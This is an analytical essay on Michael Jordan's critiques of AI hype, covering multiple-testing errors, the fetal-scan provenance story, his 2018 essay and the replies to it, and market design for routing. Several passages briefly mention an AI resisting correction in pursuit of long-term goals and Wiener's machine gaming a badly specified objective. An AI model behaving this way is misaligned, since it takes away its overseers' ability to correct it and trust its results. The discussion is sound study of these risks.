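The last threshold is 5% divided by one million, which keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%. Collecting more data recovers the lost discoveries. With about three and a half times as many people, the 0.001% threshold would yield 800 true findings and still only ten false ones. The danger therefore comes from widening the search without tightening the threshold or adding enough data.

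Jordan said that statisticians had developed many such corrections over the previous 30 years, but that few people had studied how to compute them for very large data sets. He compared the situation to building thousands of bridges without any science and hoping they would stand. He expected a proper engineering discipline, with error bars on every prediction, to take decades. He later helped to develop prediction-powered inference, which is one contribution to that discipline.

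Medical research has since provided a clear example of the problem. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) examined 341 papers that each linked a single factor to a health condition, all using one US health survey. The survey's latest round has more than 700 variables, which make about 245,000 pairs. Even if no two variables were related, about 12,000 pairs would pass a 5% significance threshold.

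Twenty-eight of the papers reported a link with depression. When Suchak and colleagues corrected for 28 tests, only 13 of these links remained statistically significant. The other 15 are not necessarily false, but the true number of tests may well be higher, since nobody knows how many links researchers tried and left unpublished. The search found an average of four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in 2024 by early October. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* counts 12 papers from 2022, and 198 from 2024, that duplicated another paper's pairing of factor and condition in the same survey.

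Jordan's warning applies less to contests like ImageNet. The organisers scored each program on pictures left out of its training data, so a pattern that held there only by chance would not have helped. This is one reason deep learning could advance quickly without the error bars that he found missing from much of the machine-learning literature. But a test score is an average, and a doctor treating one patient needs to know how far to trust a single prediction.

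### The "big-data winter"

Jordan also predicted a backlash against the hype. He told Gomes that in two to five years people would say big data had come and gone and had been wrong. Researchers would then find it very hard to get money for data analysis, and important projects would suffer. He considered the field real and necessary, and was not predicting its end.

That winter did not come. Near the start of the period, big data was still attracting interest across many sciences, in both the public and private sectors, according to the National Academies' *Refining the Concept of Scientific Inference When Working with Big Data* (2016). The phrase "big data" went out of fashion, but by the end of the period, in 2019, companies and governments were spending more on data analysis than in 2014, increasingly under the names of machine learning and AI.

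Jordan was right about the statistics but wrong to expect that bad analysis would soon lead to the field losing its funding. A false finding is rarely exposed as publicly as a flaw in a bridge that collapses, and readers of a weak paper on diet and depression may never learn that it was wrong. Meanwhile, many companies used data for products whose success they could measure directly, such as Amazon's recommendations for books and music, which Jordan himself praised.

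### The singularity

Gomes asked whether Jordan would think more or less of someone who believed in the singularity. Jordan replied that he luckily never met such people, since he lived among engineers and mathematicians. If he did meet one, he would set aside his academic role and enjoy the conversation as he enjoys science fiction. He regarded the subject as partly philosophy and partly literature. As far as he could tell, it produced no algorithmic ideas that would help technological progress.

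This is a fair reason for an engineer to work on something else, but it is not evidence that the singularity won't happen. A forecast or warning can be right without helping anyone build anything, and Jordan himself forecast a big-data winter without offering an algorithm.

Worries about advanced AI have also contributed to at least one important algorithm since then. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train programs to do things that people can recognise but find hard to specify, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A network learned to score the clips so as to predict the answers:

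probability of preferring clip A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

This is the logistic curve again, so a clip that leads by two points has an 88% chance of being preferred. A second network learned to act in ways that earned high scores, and it learned the backflip from about an hour of human feedback. Developers later used the same approach to train LLMs to follow instructions.

Christiano and colleagues gave several motives, including concern about a mismatch between human values and the objectives of AI systems, for which they cited Bostrom's 2014 work and others. This influence is easy to exaggerate, because other researchers had already trained programs on human ratings and the formula comes from a 1952 statistical model. Still, the concern, which Jordan might have classed as philosophy, helped motivate a practical method.

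When Gomes asked whether a machine would pass the Turing test by being mistaken for a person in conversation, Jordan said he expected abilities in speech, vision and language to accumulate slowly. There would probably be no single moment when people would want to announce "a new intelligent entity in the universe". He said intelligence did not have to belong to one machine, because people could notice that the infrastructure around them had become more intelligent. He confirmed, in reply to Gomes, that by "intelligent" he meant "useful". His prediction therefore concerns how people will experience the technology, and it leaves open how capable any one system might become. Gradual progress would give people more time to notice and correct mistakes, but it could still lead to dangerous machines.

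## The 2018 essay: "The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet"

Jordan stated these objections most fully in *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, an essay posted on the blogging site Medium in April 2018. Harvard Data Science Review republished it in 2019 with commentaries by other researchers. The revolution he says is missing is a new branch of engineering. Jordan argues that companies and public services already run systems that collect data on millions of people and act on it, but build them without settled principles. In a May 2018 blog post about the essay, the Computing Community Consortium (2018), an American group that promotes computing research, highlighted his warning that public discussion of AI could blind people to most of what the technology involves.

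Jordan opens with the fear and fascination that a rival intelligence inspires. He then tells a story in which computers and data contribute to a life-or-death decision, and the question of whether machines can think doesn't arise.

### The white spots on the scan

In about 2004, when Jordan's wife was pregnant, a geneticist pointed out white spots around the heart of the fetus on an ultrasound scan. She told the couple that these were markers for Down syndrome and that their risk had gone up to 1 in 20. They could find out for certain through amniocentesis, in which a doctor uses a needle to draw off fluid from around the fetus, but the procedure had a roughly 1 in 300 chance of killing the fetus.

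Jordan looked into the numbers and found that the link between the spots and Down syndrome rested on a British analysis from about ten years earlier. He also noticed that the scanner in the room had a few hundred more pixels per square inch than the one in the British study. A sharper scanner can show specks an older one would have missed, so he told the geneticist that the spots were probably false positives, literally "white noise". She replied that this explained why Down syndrome diagnoses had gone up when the new machine arrived. The couple declined the amniocentesis, and a few months later they had a healthy daughter.

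The scanner matters because a marker is informative only if it is more common in affected pregnancies than in unaffected ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

odds after the scan = odds before the scan × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of affected fetuses with the marker divided by the share of unaffected fetuses with it. Jordan gives neither a starting risk nor a likelihood ratio, so the numbers here are illustrative. If the odds of Down syndrome before the scan are 1 to 380, and the old scanner shows spots 20 times as often in affected fetuses as in unaffected ones, then finding spots raises the odds to 20 to 380, or 1 to 19, which is a risk of 1 in 20.

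If the new scanner shows spots in five times as many unaffected fetuses and the same number of affected ones, the likelihood ratio drops from 20 to 4. The odds are then 4 to 380, or 1 to 95, and the risk is 1 in 96. If the spots are pure noise, they are equally common in both groups, so the ratio is 1 and the risk stays at its starting level of 1 in 381.

The table applies these ratios to 38,100 pregnancies, of which 100 are affected. The last column assumes that every woman whose scan shows spots has an amniocentesis.

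| Case | Affected fetuses with spots | Unaffected fetuses with spots | Risk if spots appear | Fetuses lost to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 20 | 380 | 1 in 20 | about 1 |
| New scanner | 20 | 1,900 | 1 in 96 | about 6 |
| Spots are noise | 5 | 1,900 | 1 in 381 | about 6 |

With the old scanner, doctors find about 15 affected pregnancies for each fetus they lose. If the spots are noise, the fetuses lost outnumber the affected pregnancies found. A geneticist who relies on the old study would tell the parents "1 in 20" in every case.

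Medical research has largely supported Jordan's suspicion. In *Isolated echogenic foci in the fetal heart*, Prefumo, Presti and colleagues (2001) studied pregnancies at a London hospital, comparing 239 in which the spots were the only unusual finding with 7,449 in which the scan was normal. They found no cases of Down syndrome in the first group and three in the second. The numbers were too small to rule out a modest effect, but the upper limit for the women with spots was 15 cases per 1,000, far below the 50 per 1,000 that a risk of 1 in 20 implies. They also noted that doctors were detecting the spots increasingly often, partly because of modern equipment.

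The British researchers were just as concerned about a problem that Jordan does not mention, which is that groups of patients differ in risk. Their hospital had already screened these women earlier in pregnancy, and that screening had picked up 15 of 21 affected pregnancies before the later scan. The remaining women had a lower starting risk, so the same spots indicated a smaller risk for them. *Significance of an echogenic intracardiac focus in fetuses* (1998) covered both high-risk and low-risk pregnancies and reported abnormal chromosomes in 14 of 290 fetuses with the spots. That is about 1 in 21, close to the figure the geneticist gave, although it includes other chromosomal disorders as well. Jordan does not name the British study, so the origin of her figure remains unknown. But a figure from a mixed group would overstate the risk for a low-risk mother even if both hospitals had the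 same scanner.

"White noise" was a slight exaggeration, because the spots are usually real and probably consist of tiny deposits of mineral or fibrous tissue in the heart muscle. Oyelese, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modernizing reporting and communication of isolated echogenic intracardiac foci*, put the likelihood ratio for Down syndrome at about 1.5 to 3 when there is no other finding. With the illustrative starting odds above, that gives a risk of between 1 in 254 and 1 in 128. Some reported spots are mistakes, however. In a Welsh study described by Jones, Battaglia and colleagues (2024) in *Echogenic intracardiac foci detection and location in the second-trimester ultrasound*, a panel re-examined 858 scans with reported spots and confirmed only 615.

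The other number in the story is well supported. *Foetal loss after chorionic villus sampling and amniocentesis in twin pregnancies* cites a pooled estimate that amniocentesis causes miscarriage in 0.35% of single pregnancies, or about 1 in 286.

### A failure of provenance

Jordan estimated that thousands of couples worldwide heard the same diagnosis on the same day. Many would have chosen amniocentesis, and some would have lost a healthy baby. He does not show the calculation, so the toll is a guess, but even a small excess risk does a lot of harm when a whole medical system exposes patients to it every day.

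Jordan traces the error to what database researchers call provenance, meaning where data came from, what conclusions people drew from them, and how far those conclusions apply to the present case. Everyone involved may have done their job competently. The British researchers could have been right about their scanner, the geneticist passed on a published finding, and the new machine took better pictures. But nobody had the job of checking whether a number from one machine still held on another. Jordan blames the design of the system, and the mistake did not depend on how intelligent any machine in it was. He writes that a trained person could sort out such a case individually, but medicine needed a "planetary-scale" system that could do so for everyone without such close human attention.

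Events since 2018 support Jordan only in part. The biggest improvement has come from a better test, which has solved much of the problem without a large system for tracking provenance. Oyelese and colleagues explain that this blood test, introduced in 2011, examines fragments of DNA in the mother's blood and detects more than 99% of fetuses with Down syndrome. After a reassuring result, the remaining risk is typically below 1 in 10,000, and a marker that tripled it would still leave it below about 1 in 3,300.

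But the old way of reporting the spots has continued after the reasons for it disappeared. In November 2026 Oyelese and colleagues wrote that practice had changed little and still varied widely, partly because doctors feared lawsuits if they left something out. The reports can do harm even when no amniocentesis follows. In one study they describe, doctors had told 82% of women who learned about a similar marker that it was probably harmless, but weeks later 62% still believed it posed some risk. More than twenty years after the Jordans' scan, hospitals had a far better test but were still passing on a warning that predated it. This strongly supports Jordan's view that improving the parts does not automatically repair the system.

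### Human-imitative AI, IA and II

Jordan says people use "AI" as an "intellectual wildcard", a term so loose that it makes the technology hard to reason about. Most of what they called AI in 2018 was machine learning, which Amazon was already using around 2000 to detect fraud and predict its supply needs. He proposes three separate terms.

Human-imitative AI is the aspiration to build, in software and hardware, an entity with human-level intelligence that would seem to be "one of us", mentally if not physically. Its founders wanted to capture reasoning and thought. Other fields, such as statistics and control theory, had concentrated on more basic abilities like those of a squirrel, which perceives the forest in three dimensions and leaps from branch to branch. Jordan argued that reasoning was still elusive after sixty years, and that the successes people now credited to AI had mostly come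 from these other fields. One of his examples was backpropagation, which has its roots in control theory.

Intelligence augmentation (IA) means using computation and data to extend what people can do. A search engine extends a person's memory and factual knowledge, and translation software lets people who don't share a language communicate. Artists can use computer-generated sounds and images as a palette. Jordan believed in 2018 that none of these services involved high-level thought, and that they matched strings of text and did arithmetic, producing patterns that people used.

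Jordan uses "intelligent infrastructure" (II) to mean a web of computation, data and physical things that makes people's surroundings safer, more interesting and more supportive. His main example is a medical system that would have caught the error in the scan. It would link doctors and devices with information from DNA, blood tests, the environment and the scientific literature, and track how reliable and relevant each piece was, as banks track payments. He foresaw problems with privacy, liability and security, but thought engineers could overcome them.

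Intelligent infrastructure (II) poses technical problems that are not central to copying a human mind. The knowledge it relies on is spread across many places, changes quickly and is inconsistent. Data is plentiful for some people and scarce for most. Competing hospitals or companies have to find ways to share what they know. Jordan also wanted II to include prices and incentives so that it could create markets, for example between musicians and listeners.

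The three terms describe purposes, so one system can fit all of them. An LLM that drafts a doctor's letters learned to write by imitating human text, helps the doctor do more in a day, and may become part of the hospital's infrastructure. The terms are more useful for asking what a project is for than for classifying systems.

### McCarthy, Wiener and the name "AI"

Jordan also explains how the term "artificial intelligence" came to cover so much. John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, coined it, apparently to set his plans apart from those of Norbert Wiener, an older professor at MIT. Wiener called his own vision of intelligent systems "cybernetics" and tied it closely to statistics, control theory and information theory, while McCarthy emphasised logic. Jordan finds it ironic that Wiener's methods now dominate the work done under McCarthy's term.

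McCarthy confirmed this motive in his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays about the field by philosophers and social scientists. He wrote that he had invented the term partly to escape association with cybernetics. He thought cybernetics was wrong to concentrate on analogue feedback, and he did not want to have to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

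Other details of Jordan's account fit the historical record less well. He dates the phrase to the late 1950s, but McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) had already used it in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. The two camps also overlapped. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was one of the proposal's four signatories, and its list of topics included networks of artificial neurons.

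More importantly, the founders may not have wanted to imitate people at all. McCarthy wrote in the review that they had not considered human behaviour "except as a clue to possible effective ways of doing tasks". By his account, they created AI as a branch of computer science, not psychology. He was relying on memory decades later, and the founders did write in their proposal that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. But their practical aim was to build machines, by whatever method worked, that could use language, form abstractions, improve themselves and solve kinds of problems that only humans could then solve.

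Jordan's term therefore suggests a narrower goal than many AI researchers have had. It is fairly easy to argue that engineers need not copy a person, but harder to argue that they have little to gain from a machine that can solve almost any problem a person can.

### Why imitation is not sufficient

Jordan then argues that work on human-imitative AI is not the best or only way to make progress on intelligence augmentation (IA) and intelligent infrastructure (II), and that people should not simply wait for more successes like those it has had in vision, speech, games and robotics. He acknowledges that these are among machine learning's most celebrated successes, but says they were limited and, more importantly, that success in these areas is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for solving the problems of IA and II.

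He supports the claim about sufficiency with self-driving cars. Laid out step by step, the argument runs:

1. A transport system of self-driving cars has to solve many engineering problems that have little to do with a human driver's skills.
2. A machine that imitates a human driver supplies only those skills.
3. So building such a machine would not be sufficient for building the transport system.

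Jordan expected the eventual system to look more like air-traffic control than like today's roads, where inattentive drivers each look ahead and barely coordinate.

A standard example from the study of traffic shows why driving skill may not be enough. Suppose 1,000 cars travel from a suburb to a city every morning. The ring road always takes 60 minutes. The short road takes 0.06 minutes for each car that uses it, so it takes 30 minutes with 500 cars and 60 minutes with all 1,000. The short road is faster as long as anyone is on the ring road, so drivers keep switching until all 1,000 cars use the short road and everyone takes an hour. Directing half of them to the ring road would cut the average to 45 minutes. If machines replaced all the drivers, and drove and chose routes exactly as well as people do, the journey would still take an hour.

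The argument is convincing for a machine that can only drive, but weaker for one that matched people in everything, because people also design traffic systems and invented air-traffic control. Jordan answers that copying human intelligence also copies its limits. People have biases and lapses, and they did not evolve to make decisions for millions of others under the kinds of uncertainty that arise in large systems. That is true, but people have partly overcome these limits with mathematics and institutions, and a machine with human abilities could use both.

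The transport example also sets a high standard for success. Some companies now sell rides in driverless cars without reorganising a city's traffic. Imitating a driver may be enough for that business and still fall well short of what Jordan wanted for society.

### The artificial chemist

Some people argue that human-imitative AI deserves priority because a machine with human-level intelligence would be the best hope of solving every other problem, including those of IA and II. Jordan replies that this has little precedent in the history of engineering. Civil engineers did not begin by imagining an artificial bricklayer. If the goal was to build chemical factories, he asks, should people first have created an artificial chemist and left it to work out how to build one? The argument can be put as follows:

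1. Civil and chemical engineering developed without anyone first building a machine that could do a skilled person's job.
2. IA and II are like those fields in the relevant respects.
3. So human-imitative AI is not necessary for IA and II.

The conclusion holds even without the analogy, because search engines and recommendation systems were already in use. But it doesn't refute the people Jordan is criticising. They claim that a human-level machine would be the best route, and a route can be the best without being necessary.

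To answer them, Jordan needs the second premise, that a general problem-solver would be no more useful to today's engineers than an artificial chemist would have been to the founders of chemical engineering. There are several reasons to doubt this. An artificial chemist would have done one job, which human chemists could already do. A general problem-solver could work on both chemistry and hospital records, so the cost of inventing it would be spread over many fields. If it were software, its owners could run thousands of copies at once. It might also help to design its successors, a possibility that McCarthy and colleagues listed for study in 1955. And early chemical engineers did not really reject the artificial chemist, because nobody at the time had any idea how to build one.

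Jordan's argument also depends on when a general problem-solver arrives. Suppose engineers working directly on a safer medical system would need 20 years. If a general problem-solver arrived after 5 years and finished the job in another 3, the direct approach would look slow. If it arrived after 40 years, anyone who had waited for it would have wasted two decades, and patients would have suffered in the meantime. Jordan wrote in 2018 that the field was very far from human-imitative AI, and on that assumption his advice was sensible. Someone who expects general problem-solvers soon can share his preference for socially useful systems and still reject this argument for it.

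His own story is a good test of what such a machine would add. An artificial geneticist with only the British study and the picture would also have given the risk as 1 in 20, however intelligent it was. If it could look up both scanners, it could notice the mismatch, as Jordan did, and warn the parents, and copies of it could do the same for every couple that day. The facts were available, but the hospital lacked someone with the training and the motive to compare them. Supplying more intelligence at low cost is one way to fill that gap. It would still depend on somebody having recorded the scanner's resolution and on hospitals being willing to share their data, which are the problems Jordan wanted engineers to work on.

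He considered that a machine might go beyond imitation, correcting human errors and scaling up to problems of any size. He called this science fiction and said such speculation should not be the "principal strategy" for dealing with problems that were already emerging. This is a good reason not to rely entirely on such a machine arriving, but, like his 2014 remarks on the singularity, it is not evidence that nobody can build one.

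### The charge of distraction

In the essay, Jordan says very little about whether AI could be catastrophic and does not discuss extinction. He blames the "thrill (and fear)" of limited progress for excessive media attention, and near the end he sets aside both dreams and nightmares of superhuman machines. He never examines whether people could keep control of such a machine.

Jordan's main objection is that all this attention distracts people from designing infrastructure and narrows the conversation to a few companies and academic specialities, when social scientists and the wider public should have a say. He also thinks the excitement about deep learning distracts AI researchers from hard problems in their own field, including giving language systems meaning and reasoning, working out what causes what, representing uncertainty, and building systems that "formulate and pursue long-term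 goals". Jordan presents the last of these simply as unfinished research, but it is central to the case for worrying about advanced AI, since a system with long-term goals of its own could have a reason to resist correction.

The charge of distraction has since become a standard reply to warnings about extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) defines the "Distraction Argument" as the claim that focusing on hypothetical catastrophes takes attention and resources away from the harms of present AI systems, and cites a 2023 *Nature* editorial as one example. Jordan's version came five years before that editorial and is broader. He blames enthusiasm for human-like machines at least as much as fear of them, and he is concerned about useful systems that nobody is building as well as existing harm.

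Either version needs evidence that one kind of attention displaces the other, and Jordan gives no figures on funding, research papers or careers. In places, his own account of the field's history is evidence against this, since he describes search, fraud detection and recommendation systems as great successes that engineers achieved largely out of public view. He could reply that companies had strong commercial reasons to solve those problems, but little to gain from checking whether an old British study still applied to a new scanner. In that case, part of the neglect comes from a lack of customers, which less talk about superhuman machines would not change.

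His choice of Wiener as the thinker whose agenda had prevailed is also hard to reconcile with his dismissal of nightmares. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a machine that learns to win a war game whose rules do not match what the country wants. It might find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices the country's survival. He also recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom goes on fetching water until the boy is about to drown. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, remarks on how closely these passages match later worries about AI. Wiener's machine only has to be good at pursuing a badly specified objective; it does not have to resemble a person. The large automated decision systems that Jordan wants engineers to build could have the same fault.

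## Replies to the essay and Jordan's answers, 2019 to 2021

Harvard Data Science Review printed 11 commentaries on Jordan's essay in its first issue, in 2019. Many of the commentators agreed that the field had focused too much on imitating human thought. By Jordan's own count, only two, Brendan McCord and the financial economist Andrew Lo, rejected that view. Jordan replied to them all in "Dr. AI or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Economics", a title adapted from Stanley Kubrick's film comedy about nuclear war.

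The rejoinder is milder than the essay. Jordan now called human-imitative AI a "grand and worthy" discipline and granted that science fiction helps people think about the distant consequences of technology. He objected to treating a thinking computer as the main goal and expecting it to solve everyone's problems. The dispute was therefore about how much of the field's effort and attention research on machine reasoning deserved, not whether researchers should do it at all.

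### Agreement, and "recycled intelligence"

Emmanuel Candès, John Duchi and Chiara Sabatti of Stanford University were among the essay's warmest supporters. Eponymous Pickle's *AI Revolution has not arrived Yet?* (2019) reprints the opening of their commentary, in which they agree that one label should not cover so many activities and warn that the confusion affects research and teaching. They quoted Heidegger on language as the master of man, and Jordan replied by citing Wittgenstein on the limits of language. They also agreed with Jordan that imitating people copies their limits, and he added that technology had been useful because it let people detect light the eye cannot see.

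The phrase Jordan liked best was "recycled intelligence", which came from the Stanford statistician David Donoho. Donoho used it to describe how companies record what people do when they face a task, then use the records to make new decisions. *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?*, a post on the economist Timothy Taylor's blog, Conversable Economist, quotes a passage in which Donoho accepts that recycled decisions may score better than human ones, because a machine does not get tired or act on impulse. But he denies that they extend what people can do, and warns that they may be systematically wrong. His example is a spellchecker, which can introduce as many errors as it removes when the writer already spells well.

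A small calculation shows how both of Donoho's points can be true. Suppose three people label each picture in a collection, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right more often than any of them:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

A program that learned to reproduce the majority's answers could therefore be right about 90% of the time. But if all three people mistake the same kind of wolf for a dog, the program will learn that mistake too, and more labels from the same people will not correct it.

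Jordan thought "recycled intelligence" was exactly right for supervised learning, in which a program trains on examples that come with the correct answers, but said it did not fit AlphaGo. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, tried out vast numbers of moves in a simulator and kept the ones that worked. Because the rules of Go determine who has won, such a program can discover moves that no person has played. Jordan thus gave a counterexample to any claim that machines can only reuse human skill. He could fairly reply that engineers have an exact simulator for Go but nothing comparable for a hospital.

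The roboticist Rodney Brooks shared Jordan's surprise that so many people selling AI thought the original goals of McCarthy and Turing were within reach. Jordan suggested retiring the Turing test before somebody announced that they had solved it. Another commentator, Maria Fasli, focused on the abilities machines still lacked, especially the human ability to apply a lesson from one problem to a completely different one. Jordan drew attention to her remarks so that nobody would think he opposed research on such abilities.

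Jordan replied more sharply when Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, praised industry's part in the field. He agreed that industry's part was essential, but accused companies of promising that AI would solve problems it was not remotely ready to solve. He thought this promise helped them avoid the harder question of whether a business that depends on advertising is healthy for its users.

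### Lo and Grosz

Lo wanted computer models of how people think, including their frailties and lapses, so that designers could build tools to improve human decisions. Jordan found this reasonable but said it was just intelligence augmentation (IA) under another description, perhaps "stupidity mitigation". They also disagreed about the field's history. Lo saw AI as a once-unified field that success was splitting apart. Jordan said that machine learning had produced impressive results with help from statistics and optimisation. He guessed that somebody, probably in a Californian company's public relations department, then started calling it AI because it sounded better.

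Jordan endorsed Lo's line that modern AI is "too powerful a set of tools to entrust to the likes of Homo sapiens". He took it as a remark about statistics, since people readily see patterns in chance and mistake correlation for cause, although it sounds like a warning of catastrophe. As a joke example, he said that researchers on the West Coast of the United States shared his views and those on the East Coast did not, a pattern that fitted all the commentaries he had discussed so far.

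The joke illustrates a danger Jordan described to Gomes in 2014, that a search through enough combinations will turn up perfect patterns by chance. Better statistics would guard against this sort of error. But Lo's line also applies to people who use a powerful tool to do harm on purpose, and they may understand their data very well.

In *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan’s article “Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn’t Happened Yet”*, the computer scientist Barbara Grosz (2019) praised his call for an engineering discipline whose systems work as claimed, but said his essay left out a lesson from history and a crucial dimension of the engineering challenge. Jordan replied on the history, which he took to be the old rivalry between AI and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use machines. He declined to join either camp because neither had shown much interest in statistics,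 optimisation or the other fields behind the recent progress. If he had to choose, he would accept the human-computer interaction label in a broad sense, since he cared more about connecting computers with the outside world than about exploring an inner world of thought.

### The Martians and the food supply

McCord raised the most basic objection, asking what should guide researchers if they did not follow the brain. He found it very hard to imagine any other kind of intelligence. He also accused Jordan of contradicting himself about whether a revolution was under way. Jordan replied briefly to the charge of contradiction, saying that cheap data, cheap computing and better analysis were revolutionary forces, but that nobody had yet solved the problems they created.

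He answered the first by imagining Martian computer scientists who study Earth for ideas. They notice human brains, but each has around a hundred billion complicated neurons, and the Martians cannot work out the principles by which the network thinks. Then they notice that almost every restaurant in a city has the ingredients for every dish on its menu, day after day. Nobody directs this, and the farmers, drivers, wholesalers and cooks involved make local decisions, each with a small part of the relevant information.

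Jordan's argument has three steps:

1. A system is intelligent if it adapts to changing conditions, withstands shocks, and works at small and large scale over a long time.
2. A city's food supply does all of this.
3. So a city's food supply is intelligent.

The first step of the argument counts too many things as intelligent. Mammals' temperature regulation adapts to changing weather, works in mice and elephants, and has lasted for millions of years, but few people would call it intelligent. The objection that only the cooks and farmers are thinking does not help much either, because single neurons do not think, and Jordan pointed out that many market decisions require so little from a person that a machine could make them.

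A market is better described as good at coordination than as intelligent. It solves a problem that no participant could solve alone, which is how to share out scarce goods among people whose needs nobody fully knows. If a drought ruins the tomato crop, the price rises, and cooks who can easily use something else will do so without ever hearing about the drought. But a market does not by itself explain why the drought happened or design a crop that would survive the next one, although it can reward a person who does. It also responds only to demand backed by money, so residents who can't pay may go hungry in a city where the restaurants are full.

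The story is still a valid reply to McCord, because engineers can copy a system that coordinates well whatever they call it. It has no bearing on whether machines will match human thinking. The Martians gave up on the brain because they could not find its principles, but engineers have trained large networks to do useful things without first finding those principles.

### Paying for the faster road

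Jordan wanted to add economics to the mixture of computing and statistics that people call AI, not to replace computer science with it. He began with recommendation systems. An online shop can recommend one book to a million customers, because the publisher can print more copies. The same method causes trouble when the thing it recommends is scarce. Jordan gave the example of an app that suggests routes to an airport. It helps when a few drivers use it, but if most drivers follow the same advice they create a traffic jam.

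Suppose 1,000 drivers can take road A or road B. Road B always takes 25 minutes, and road A slows down as it fills:

minutes on A = 10 + (cars on A ÷ 50)

The first driver to use the app sees an empty road A and saves almost 15 minutes. If the app then sends everyone there, each trip takes 30 minutes, longer than on road B. If drivers can see the true times and choose freely, they move to B until 750 are left on A and both roads take 25 minutes. That is still wasteful, because a driver who joins A slows down everyone else on it and has no reason to care.

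Average travel time is lowest when 375 cars use A. Those cars take 17.5 minutes and the other 625 take 25, for an average of about 22. A charge on A can produce this split. If all drivers value their time equally, the charge must equal the value of the 7.5 minutes that A saves them. The drivers are then no better off than under free choice unless somebody returns the money or spends it on something they want.

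The case for a charge is stronger when some people are in more of a hurry than others. Suppose saving a minute is worth 40 cents to 375 of the drivers and 10 cents to the rest. The faster road is then worth $3 to a hurried driver and 75 cents to an unhurried one, so a charge of $1.50 leaves all the hurried drivers and no others on A. Even after paying, each hurried driver gains $1.50 compared with free choice, and the others lose nothing.

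| How drivers end up on A | Cars on A | Average trip | Total value of time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app sends everyone | 1,000 | 30 minutes | $6,375 |
| Drivers choose freely | 750 | 25 minutes | $5,313 |
| The app picks 375 at random | 375 | 22 minutes | $4,715 |
| Drivers pay $1.50 | 375 | 22 minutes | $4,188 |

The last two rows have the same average trip, but the charge saves another $527 worth of time by putting people who are in a hurry on the faster road. This is why Jordan opposed simply assigning people to routes. He thought no company could collect enough data to know who is in a hurry, because that depends on the person, the day and the moment. He also thought people shouldn't want a company to try, since it would have to pry into their private thoughts. He preferred a market in which stretches of road bid for drivers, and drivers decide on the spot what a quicker trip is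 worth.

Payment also makes the answers more honest. If the app merely asked, every driver would have a reason to claim to be late. But what people will pay depends on their wealth as well as their hurry. A cleaner about to miss a flight may refuse a charge that a banker with an hour to spare pays without thinking. Jordan wrote that drivers would pay in "some currency", which need not be money, so a city could address this by giving everyone the same number of credits each week.

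Jordan accepted that markets need regulation and compared them to gravity, which sometimes brings down a bridge but which no civil engineer can ignore. The comparison makes regulation sound too easy, because companies look for ways around new rules, while gravity does not change when engineers learn to resist it. Taylor, writing on Conversable Economist, could think of many concerns about the argument but still thought it had force.

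### Hanson and the "parlour trick"

Hanson had answered the essay in a piece titled "AI: Nope, the revolution is here and this time it is the real thing". When he and Jordan discussed it in June 2021, in a conversation published by AIhub, they agreed on more than the title suggests. Hanson did not expect a bigger network to suddenly become intelligent, and he foresaw another backlash against neural networks. But he insisted that something important was happening, because these systems were developing abilities that nobody could predict from the underlying statistics.

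One of Jordan's examples was a translation system that Google researchers had presented at a conference in about 2017. It worked extremely well, although the researchers told him that they knew little about syntax and had not really worked with a linguist. Jordan doubted that this approach would be very successful in the real world. Hanson replied that it already was, since people used it in all sorts of situations. Hanson had the stronger argument, and Jordan's own essay had named translation as a useful form of intelligence augmentation (IA).

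Jordan and Hanson then discussed DeepMind. Jordan said that its game-playing programs ran existing algorithms on massive hardware, and he called the result a "parlour trick" with beautiful mathematics underneath. He thought more highly of its work on protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's three-dimensional shape. Hanson was inclined to dismiss that success as a better score on a benchmark, but Jordan said that it would be a lasting contribution to knowledge, even though it had not solved the whole problem. His judgement has held up well, as Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

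Jordan refused to call the folding program AI and described it as optimisation combined with biological knowledge. He ranked the two achievements by their usefulness to people, and his ranking is easy to defend by that standard. Hassabis had described DeepMind's strategy as solving intelligence first and everything else afterwards, which Jordan called wrong on many levels. The folding program is mixed evidence about that strategy. It solved a hard problem without general intelligence, which supports Jordan, but it came from a laboratory inspired by the goal of general intelligence.

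Hanson was troubled that nobody knew how deep networks worked, but Jordan was less so. He said that even nearest neighbour, a simple method that handles a new case by finding the most similar old one, would pick up patterns nobody understood if it had enough data. He cared more about what happens when such systems enter society and interact with people who have their own interests.

Jordan especially disliked the word "autonomy". He compared a world of autonomous systems to a sky full of planes that each decide where to fly, and wanted machines that communicate and cooperate instead. He said he was uncomfortable with robots that might go "haywire". So in 2021 he was worried about machines acting outside human control, though he was not thinking of superintelligence.

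His remedy was again the market, which he said can limit the effect of bad actors, give them reasons to behave, or drive them out. This is plausible when the damage is small enough for others to respond in time. Jordan noted that a car has a limited radius of danger, while a message on social media can spread without limit because copying it costs nothing. An AI agent is software, so in this respect it is more like the message than the car.

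### *How AI Fails Us*

Six months later, Jordan's objection to autonomy became part of a political argument. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) argued that the pursuit of autonomous machines gives power to very few people. Jordan was one of seven co-authors, along with the economists Daron Acemoglu and Glen Weyl and the political theorist Danielle Allen. They say they disagree about many things, so parts of the paper may not reflect his views.

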